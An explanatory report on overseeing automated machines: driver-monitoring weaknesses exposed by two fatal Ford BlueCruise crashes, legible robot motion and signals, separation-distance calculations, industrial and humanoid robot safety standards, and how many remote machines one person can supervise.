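The older method uses a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight attached to the wheel can produce torque without a hand. The sensor can also fail to detect a driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel still.

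The first fatal American crash involving partial automation happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had Tesla's Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Ford uses one in BlueCruise, its partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorway-type roads. The camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen. BlueCruise also has a hands-on mode that checks for torque, but in hands-free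 mode the camera is the only continuous check.

A driver whose vigilance has faded may still be looking at the road, and Ford didn't design this camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it can't work while the car is steering.

### From a message to the brakes

If the driver ignores the first alert, the car makes the alerts stronger. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E follows this sequence in hands-free mode:

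| What the driver does | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| Looks away from the road for 5 seconds | Shows a message on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel |
| Keeps looking at the panel for another 3 seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still doesn't look up | Gives increasingly urgent alerts, including continuous sound and vibration |
| Still doesn't look up | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane lines |

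In hands-on mode the car also gives a visual alert after 15 seconds without torque. At 30 metres per second, it covers 150 metres before the first alert about the driver's eyes and 450 metres before the first alert about the hands.

The braking at the end protects a driver who doesn't respond to the alerts at all, but a driver who looks up at each one never triggers it, however little attention he pays in between.

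### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston, Texas, in a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, switched on. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. At 74.7 mph, the car hit a Honda that was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. Neither he nor the Mustang had braked or swerved. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

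An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the Honda. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view for about 12 seconds before the impact, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. Investigators couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

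The Ford's camera system recorded where its driver looked in the last 5 seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
| --- | --- |
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage of the NTSB report gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds, which doesn't match the individual glances.) The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

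Such short glances can be enough when people expect a hazard. In one experiment the NTSB cites, half the road scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect most of them in less than half a second. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of them after a brief look. Driving on a quiet motorway at night is much closer to the second experiment.

The driver had also received two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. When the second one sounded, the Honda was already in view, about 270 metres ahead. Neither alert led to a stronger one, so he presumably looked up each time. An alert can therefore get a driver to look at the road without making him attentive enough to avoid a visible hazard.

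The car offered little protection. Above 65 mph, its cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual doesn't mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, didn't respond to the Honda either. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at that speed in the dark.

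### A glance that resets the timer

The camera system rated the driver attentive because it timed each look away separately. Its timer ran for 5 seconds but went back to zero whenever it detected a look ahead of at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for just under 5 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and look away again, without ever causing an alert:

share of time looking away = 5 / (5 + 0.2) ≈ 96%

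That is nearly 58 minutes in every hour. Few people would keep that up, and the driver in San Antonio looked away for 80% of the last 5 seconds. But the system could not distinguish his glances from those of somebody who looks at a screen once and then watches the road.

One remedy is to require a longer look at the road before the timer resets. Another is to add up all the time spent looking away. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, does both. It requires cars to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The table compares the most a driver could look away without an alert under different rules. It assumes that shorter looks at the road pause the count but don't reset it, except under Ford's rule.

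| Rule | Most time away without an alert |
| --- | --- |
| 5 seconds away; a 0.2-second look resets the timer (Ford) | 5 / 5.2 = 96% |
| 5 seconds away; only a 2-second look resets it | 5 / 7 = 71% |
| 10 seconds away in any 30; nothing resets the count | 10 / 30 = 33% |
| 10 seconds away in any 30; a 2-second look resets it | 10 / 12 = 83% |

The reset weakens the adding-up rule considerably, because if one 2-second look clears the whole count, a driver can still spend most of the time looking elsewhere. But he has to look at the road for 2 seconds about every 12 seconds, whereas under Ford's rule he could spend less than half a second of those 12 looking ahead.

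A rule without any reset can also penalise good driving. If the car counts a driver as attentive only when he looks through the windscreen, checking the side windows before changing lanes uses up some of his 10 seconds. Too many alerts of that kind would teach drivers to ignore them.

The NTSB estimates that the driver in the San Antonio crash looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the 5 to 8 seconds before each alert to the 4 seconds at the end. The minimum of 14 seems slightly too high, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash and most of the look away that triggered it happened before the 30 seconds began. The records show that the driver looked away for at least about 10 of the 30 seconds, and there may have been more that the car didn't record.

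On those figures, a strict adding-up rule would have reached its limit by the second alert, when the car was giving a warning anyway. After that, the count would have stayed at about 10 seconds while he glanced back and forth, so the car could have kept warning him or started to slow down. But under Euro NCAP's rule, a single 2-second look after the second alert would have reset the count, and there was time for one before the detailed recording began. Euro NCAP's rule is better than Ford's, but it might not have prevented this crash.

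### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another 2022 Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with hands-free BlueCruise on. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. As in the earlier crash, neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had minor injuries.

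The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. Another test found cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment, although the result doesn't show when she used it.

She was also travelling about 27 mph over the limit, which roadworks had reduced to 45 mph. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph whatever the limit. The car had a feature that adjusts its speed to the limit, but drivers could leave it off, as she probably had, or set it to allow 20 mph over. With a clear view, she could have had the Elantra in sight for nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph, compared with about 5 at the speed she was going. But another car had just swerved round the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them from her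 for part of that time.

The camera system recorded that her eyes were on the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took 2 seconds before the impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand holding a dark object with a straight edge and rounded corners, probably a phone. Phone records show no call or text at the time, but they wouldn't show whether she was using an app.

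Investigators later tested whether the camera system could distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. In a parked car of the same model, they adjusted the seat and wheel to match the photograph and asked a man to hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he put the phone away and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments.

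The camera can estimate the direction of a driver's eyes but can't see what lies between the wheel and the windscreen, so it can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road if the phone is held high enough. One test with one person is enough to prove that this weakness exists, but not to establish what the woman in Philadelphia was looking at.

The NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone and had relied too much on the automation. Because the car had warned her 26 seconds before the crash about looking away, the NTSB also suggested that the way she held the phone let her avoid alerts. She may have learned to do this, but the top of the wheel is also a convenient place to hold a phone. Alcohol could explain why she didn't react even if she was looking at the road. The San Antonio crash is better evidence about driver monitoring, because police found no sign that the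 driver was drunk and the car recorded his glances in detail.

### What the rating programmes require

As of October 2025, Euro NCAP's requirements for a top rating cover each weakness the two crashes exposed.

| | Ford Mach-E in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
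| Look ahead that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the hand | Missed in the investigators' test | Detected, including at the 9–11 and 1–3 o'clock positions on the wheel |

IIHS, the American insurers' research body, published its own test procedure in March 2024. The procedure checks how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether somebody can defeat the steering-wheel sensor, for example by attaching a weight.

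A car maker can ignore these ratings and accept a worse score. Since 2024, however, European Union law has required new models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and the requirement covers all new cars from July 2026. The United States had no equivalent requirement when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, was still researching how to test these systems.

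A system with a good rating can still have a serious weakness. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. IIHS and Consumer Reports have also reached different conclusions about some of the same cars, because they test for different things.

### Do drivers change their behaviour?

Drivers usually respond to an alert, at least for a moment. During the San Antonio trip, the car twice switched from hands-free to hands-on mode and alerted the driver to take the wheel. Both times it detected his hands within 2 seconds.

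The effect may not last. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving with hands-on systems in which drivers got a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who had learned to keep their hands on the wheel would have needed far fewer warnings.

Some drivers learn the timing of the alerts instead. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that followed drivers as they got used to the safeguards in partly automated cars. The drivers learned the sequence of alerts and found "windows of opportunity" to do other things.

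A driver who knows that the first warning is harmless can use it as a reminder to look up, and may take silence to mean that it is safe to keep looking away. This is a reasonable response to a predictable alert, but it is dangerous because the alert depends only on what the driver does. It would come at the same moment on an empty road as with a stopped car 100 metres ahead.

This evidence suggests that monitoring limits the longest looks away much better than it keeps people engaged in driving. Monitoring may still be useful, because the same drivers might look away for longer if the car never warned them, and a driver who has to look up every few seconds has some chance of seeing a hazard.

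Another approach is to share the steering with the driver, as ProPILOT Assist does. In research that the NTSB describes, cars designed this way were less precise at staying in the middle of the lane, but their drivers stayed more engaged. Drivers could feel that the steering was imperfect, so they had a reason to keep helping. This works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise also accepts small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any before the crashes.

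Homendy has a simpler solution for her own car. She often uses its adaptive cruise control but leaves the automated steering off because, she said, "I will get distracted".

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

A 2024 IIHS study found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The study covered Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and it allowed for differences such as headlight quality. Some inattention might be acceptable if partial automation prevented many crashes, but IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

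Crash-avoidance features are much more effective than partial automation. According to Homendy, an earlier IIHS study found that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 50% fewer rear-end crashes. A carmaker that advertises partial automation as a safety feature may therefore be crediting it with the benefits of the emergency braking that comes with it.

The 2024 study can't settle the question for newer cars. It covered older systems from two brands, and hands-free driving may have different effects. It also compared cars by their equipment, so it could have missed a real benefit or harm if owners seldom switched the automation on. A benefit and a harm might also have cancelled out if the car kept to its lane better but the driver noticed less.

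US rules require manufacturers to tell NHTSA about serious crashes if partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Ford reported 35 such crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The reports don't include how far people drove with the system on, so we can't calculate a crash rate or tell whether 35 is high or low.

The count is probably also incomplete, because a maker can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators called.

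### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB can't force anyone to act on its findings, but it made two recommendations to Ford about new cars. The first was to use driver monitoring that adds up short looks away, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and gives alerts early enough to keep looks away short. The second was to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers could previously turn the braking off, and to set tighter limits on speeding.

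During the investigation, Ford had defended its balance between missing a stopped vehicle and braking for nothing as consistent with the rest of the industry. If that is true, drivers of other makes shouldn't expect their cars to stop for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed either.

The investigators asked NHTSA to require the same improvements in monitoring from every maker of partly automated cars. They also want the cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer when one happens. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, and the investigators asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation, including a maximum speed that suits what the car can detect.

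They again called for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and limit or prevent driving. In the Philadelphia crash, a better camera might have detected the phone but would still have left a drunk driver overseeing the car. Congress had told the government to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024, but by March 2026 there was still no date for one.

Better emergency braking would help when monitoring fails. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to apply the brakes at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1%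 at 39 mph. The rule sets no minimum slowdown for cars going faster than 62 mph, so the actual benefit could be smaller.

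## How do people near a robot know what it will do next?

An overseer usually has a display, some training and a way to stop the machine. Someone packing boxes beside a robot arm may have only an emergency stop button, and a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has no controls. Both have to work out what the machine will do next by observing it.

People near a robot predict what it will do next largely from how it moves. *But Where Are You Going?*, an Amazon paper on mobile robots among workers, says that what matters most to people who share a space with a robot is its speed, how close it comes, how predictable it is and how it communicates its movements. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories and public places, and the paper warns that other factors may matter more in industry.

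### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a robot arm will pick up one of two cups, and a person wants the other one. If she knows the arm is going for the right-hand cup, she expects it to reach straight there. Motion that matches this expectation is predictable. If she doesn't know which cup it will take, she learns little from the start of a straight reach, because reaches for the two cups begin almost the same way. Motion is legible if it reveals the goal early, for example by swinging out to the right before reaching for the cup.

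Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, expressed both ideas mathematically. They assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one. For legibility, they modelled an observer who has seen part of the movement and gives each possible goal a weight:

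weight of a goal = prior probability × e^−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal) / e^−(lowest cost from the start to the goal)

A goal gets a high weight if the movement so far would be a sensible way to reach it. Dividing its weight by the total for all the goals gives P, the probability that the observer assigns to it. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal:

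legibility = ∫ P(true goal, given the path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the time remaining, so a correct guess counts for more near the start than near the end.

Suppose the cups are 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right. The observer starts with no idea which cup the robot will take, and each 10 cm of path costs one unit. The hand goes to the right-hand cup, either straight or along a curve that swings out as far as 25 cm to the right.

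| Distance forward | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight path | Probability of the right-hand cup, curved path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 15 cm | 60% | 82% |
| 30 cm | 75% | 91% |
| 45 cm | 90% | 96% |

If these four moments are equally spaced in time, the straight path has a legibility of about 0.62 and the curved one about 0.72. But the curved path is 9 cm longer (72 cm rather than 63 cm), so it is less predictable to someone who already knows the goal.

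The researchers tested this conflict with videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person, each heading for one of two goals. Some participants rated how well a movement matched their expectations, and others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible movements let people identify the goal sooner, while predictable ones matched their expectations better. This is good evidence that the two properties differ, although watching a video is much easier than working next to a moving arm.

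Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could stray from what people expect. Legibility improved within that limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people were less confident about the goal. The method also depends on the observer having the right goals in mind. If there were a third cup further to the right, the curved path might point to that one instead.

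*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports experiments in which predictable and legible movements improved performance on a physical task that a person and a robot did together. People also found the work more fluent and comfortable. Which kind of motion is better probably depends on what the co-worker knows. On an assembly line where the robot repeats the same task all day, workers already know its goal, so a curved path just wastes time. When the robot has to choose between several parts, it is worth moving a few extra centimetres to show its choice early.

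A robot that adapts to its user can undo some of this learning. EU-OSHA notes that people may feel they have lost control if a robot changes its behaviour without notifying them.

### Lights, projections, gaze and sound

A robot can also use a separate signal to show what it will do next, but people have to know what the signal means. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) fitted a corridor robot with an indicator light like a car's. People understood the light better after they had seen the robot use it once. Employees can easily be shown this in advance, but a visitor may first meet the robot at a blind corner, without having seen the signal before.

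Projecting the robot's path onto the floor needs less explanation. In *That's on My Mind!*, Chadalavada, Andreasson and colleagues (2015) had a robotic forklift project its route and the area it was about to occupy, and people responded better to it. The projection shows people exactly where not to stand, which a flashing light can't do, but it is harder to see in bright light or on a cluttered floor.

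A robot's gaze can help people time a handover. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing* (2014), Moon, Troniak and colleagues had a robot hand water bottles to 102 people, who reached for the bottle earlier when the robot turned its head towards the place where the handover would happen. This head movement was useful to people, unlike decorative eyes that mislead them about what a robot can see.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. In an experiment with 24 people, Cha, Fitter and colleagues (2018) found that added sounds, modelled on the robot's own operating noise, helped people tell where the robot was. Speech can carry more detail. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that a robot coordinated with people most effectively when it asked them to do something. Many people doubted the robot's statements about its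 own state unless it explained them well enough. But workers wearing ear protection in a noisy factory may not hear either speech or other sounds.

These experiments mostly measured understanding, response times or opinions. They don't show that signals prevent injuries, which are too rare for experiments of this size to detect.

### Cars that signal they will stop

Pedestrians sometimes look for eye contact with a driver before they cross. Because a driverless car has no driver to look at, engineers have proposed external displays, such as a light strip or a message that shows the car is giving way.

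It isn't clear how much pedestrians need explicit signals of what a car will do. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who encountered the apparently empty car. Pedestrians mostly coped well, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. They could probably tell that the car was going to stop when they saw it slow down.

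Before a car visibly brakes, a display can show that it is going to give way. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) tested such displays with 60 people in a walk-in virtual street. Each person faced 50 approaching cars, some with a display that lit up when the car was going to give way. People trusted the cars more with the display, and those who saw it light up a second before braking began crossed earlier than those who saw it light up a second after.

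In two of the trials, the display lit up but the car didn't stop. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road. They could have seen that the car wasn't slowing down, so they were relying on the display rather than checking the car. The danger was virtual, which may have made people bolder than they would be on a real street. On the other hand, the failure came after only a few dozen trials, whereas a city pedestrian might see thousands of accurate displays before a false one.

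One bad experience may not correct this. In a smaller virtual-reality study with 18 people, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) found that trust fell sharply after a false display but soon recovered.

A correct display can mislead people too. It applies only to the car that carries it, and a pedestrian who sees "safe to cross" may step in front of a second car in the next lane. A message such as "stopping" describes only what the first car is doing. Designers could also light the display only once the car has begun to brake, so that pedestrians can check the message against the car's movement. Pedestrians would then gain less time, and gaining time is the main benefit of a display.

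### How far away must a person be?

Signals help only people who see them, understand them and respond in time. A worker who trips, for example, can't respond to a signal light. Industrial safety rules therefore require the robot to stop, or at least to be harmless, whether or not the person has understood the signal.

One method, called speed and separation monitoring, keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. As Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain, it depends on sensors outside the robot that watch the work area. The required distance is:

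person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + robot's speed × detection time + robot's stopping travel + allowance for errors

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 second to detect her and the robot takes another 0.3 second to stop, travelling 0.2 metre as it does so. The allowance, which covers sensor error and how far someone can reach past the sensor before it responds, is 0.2 metre:

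1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.14 metres

More than half of this distance comes from the person's own movement. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, assuming the robot brakes at a steady rate.

| Change to the example | Required distance |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.14 m |
| Detection takes 0.2 second | 1.40 m |
| The robot moves at 0.5 metre per second | 0.70 m |
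| The robot's brakes are half as strong | 1.82 m |
| The person runs at 3 metres per second | 1.70 m |

Slowing the robot down helps a lot, because it stops sooner and the person covers less ground before it does. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone around the robot. The robot runs at full speed when both zones are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops if the person enters the inner one. If the zones ended at 1.14 and 2.14 metres, the robot would move at half speed with someone 1.64 metres away.

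The calculated safety distance can be too short if the assumed human speed is too low. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that an international standard, ISO 13855, prescribes human speeds of 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculated a distance it describes as conservative for a small workspace, but assumed a human speed of only 0.8 metre per second. With a total response time of 0.23 second, using 2 metres per second instead would add about 28 cm to the distance.

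A safe distance from a robot can also become too short over time. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), slower reactions, weaker braking and a less certain sensor raise the required distance by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metre of the increase. Someone standing 2 metres away would have been just far enough from the robot before, but is now 0.86 metre too close. She couldn't tell this from the robot's appearance, so somebody has to remeasure its stopping distance from time to time.

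Legible motion is still useful in such a cell because workers who can tell where the arm is going can stay out of its way. The arm then stops less often, and the workers are less tempted to switch the scanner off.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part covers complete installations. The new edition of that part, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), includes most of an earlier specification for people and robots working in a shared space.

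The new edition states that "collaborative" can describe only an application, which is the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. It doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". This makes sense because an arm gentle enough to touch someone is not safe when it holds a knife.

The standard covers three ways of sharing a space:

- **Hand-guided control:** a person leads the robot by hand.
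- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows or stops to keep its distance. The annex on calculating that distance is now a binding part of the standard.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to cause harm.

The last method distinguishes a blow from which the hand can bounce away from one that traps it against a table, which is more dangerous. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body and requires the company installing the robot to measure the contact. The limits are in an annex that is formally guidance, but the duty to measure is in the main text. A robot can meet a limit by moving more slowly or by having rounded edges and soft surfaces that spread the force.

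The company must also assess the risks of 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. Its handbook must state the stopping distances and how many people the installation is designed for. Other requirements guard against tampering with safety settings, because someone who shortened the protective distance in the software could make the robot dangerous without changing anything a worker can see.

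ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This one protects working adults in places closed to the public and doesn't cover robots in shops, streets or homes.

### Who gets hurt

Deaths involving robots are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 in 26 years. Men accounted for 85% of them. Fixed robots were involved in 83%, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of those workers were maintaining a robot at the time.

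Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, looked at severe injuries that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022:

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Neither study can show which kind of robot is more dangerous, because that depends on how many robots there were and how long people spent near them. The counts are also probably incomplete. Layne found the deaths by searching for keywords and could have missed a record that called the robot a "machine".

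Still, the maintenance deaths fit the way industrial robots work. In normal production, a fence or scanner keeps people away from a powerful arm, but a technician has to go inside, sometimes with the power on, to clear a jam or find a fault. An arm that has paused until the next part arrives on the conveyor looks just like one that is switched off, and clearing the jam can trigger the signal that restarts it. Legible motion cannot warn the technician of that first movement.

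The safest protection is to cut the power and lock it off, with the technician keeping the key. When the robot has to move during the work, the technician can hold a switch that allows movement only while it is pressed halfway. Letting go or squeezing hard in a panic stops the robot. The standard also limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second, which leaves more time to get clear. Its rules for remote control give priority to the person on the spot, which matters if a colleague elsewhere can start the machine over a network.

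### Robots that can fall over

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, but a humanoid robot has to balance and may fall on somebody if it loses power. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most existing robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable by itself. BSI, the British standards body, says the standards leave a gap in factories because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

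The separation calculation is also harder for a walking robot. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the person. The paper therefore reports only a worst-case distance, which it doesn't claim is certified. If the robot in the example above were a humanoid that took 1 second to stop and travelled half a metre while stopping, the required distance would rise from 1.14 to 2.56 metres. If it were 1.7 metres tall and then fell towards the person, she would need to be more than 4 metres away.

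ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels. In 2026 it was consulting on a committee draft, which is an early stage. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, with publication planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Part 1 covers only the robot. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow, and neither part will apply where the public has access.

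Draft guidelines that the Chinese government opened for comment in August 2026 call for a full system of humanoid standards by 2028, including safety and ethics, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). The industry ministry has also proposed a mandatory ethics standard, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). It would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on and to get a user's explicit confirmation before any intimate physical contact.

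Manufacturers in China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 without waiting for any of these standards, and a ministry official expected the year's total to pass 100,000. Until the international standard is ready, a factory can use a humanoid behind a fence, like any other industrial robot, provided the fence is strong enough and far enough away to contain the robot if it falls over.

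## Can one person oversee many machines, or a machine far away?

Someone who works beside a robot can see and hear it, but other overseers sit in an office, perhaps in another country, and know only what the machine's cameras and sensors send them. Companies accept this limitation partly because one person at a desk can look after several machines.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance while watching video from the vehicle. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control, and a person responds to its requests for help with answers or suggestions about what it could do. For example, if a driverless taxi can't determine whether a row of cones closes its lane, a helper might draw a path round them. The SAE definition of remote assistance, given in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus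 Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers only "information or advice".

If a remotely driven car loses its connection for two seconds, it has no driver during that time. A car with remote assistance can keep driving itself, or stop and wait. Remote assistance is therefore safer in principle, provided that the car can detect when it needs help and has somewhere safe to wait.

Koopman disputes the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a person can be a driver without an accelerator pedal, because giving the vehicle one input is enough. He suggests that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, may drop to partial automation for a few tens of seconds while they request help. That label fits the helpers' work poorly, since partial automation requires somebody to watch the road throughout. But a helper's advice can determine whether a car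 moves, and then a wrong answer may be as dangerous as a steering mistake.

### What distance takes away

A remote driver has to infer from camera images when the car is braking, tilting or sliding on ice, which a driver inside would feel. The images are usually flat, which makes distances harder to judge. Even if the cameras cover every direction, the driver can look at only part of the view at once.

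Video from a distant machine also arrives late. Suppose someone is remotely driving a car at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a child steps into the road. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to arrive and the command to brake takes another 150 to return, the car travels about 4 metres further than it would with the same driver on board. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

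Such a delay matters much less when a car has already stopped at some traffic cones and is waiting for help. A remote assistant's bigger problem is joining partway through the drive. A driver who has been on the road for ten minutes may have noticed that the traffic lights are out or that a cyclist keeps changing lanes, but the assistant has to work this out from a few seconds of video, and may never have driven in that city.

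### How many machines can one person serve?

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". A simple estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, one person can oversee 20 / 2 + 1 = 11 machines. While the first machine works alone for 20 minutes, the person can give ten others 2 minutes each before the first needs help again.

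Interaction time has to include the time the person needs to understand what has happened to each machine. If that adds a minute, the fan-out falls to 20 / 3 + 1, or about 7.7, so the person can serve seven machines. A designer could therefore raise the number without improving the machines, by building a display that quickly shows what is wrong with each one.

### Why random requests lower the number

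The fan-out estimate assumes that machines need help one at a time. In practice, several sometimes need help at once and sometimes none do, and the person can't use the idle time to get ahead on later problems.

Suppose each machine asks for help about once an hour and each request takes 1.5 minutes on average. The machine works alone for the other 58.5 minutes, so its fan-out is 58.5 / 1.5 + 1 = 40. A simple model of a queue gives a less generous picture:

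average wait = share of time busy × average time per request / (1 − share of time busy)

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Requests that wait more than 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | 0.5 min | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 min | 9% |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 min | 33% |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 min | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

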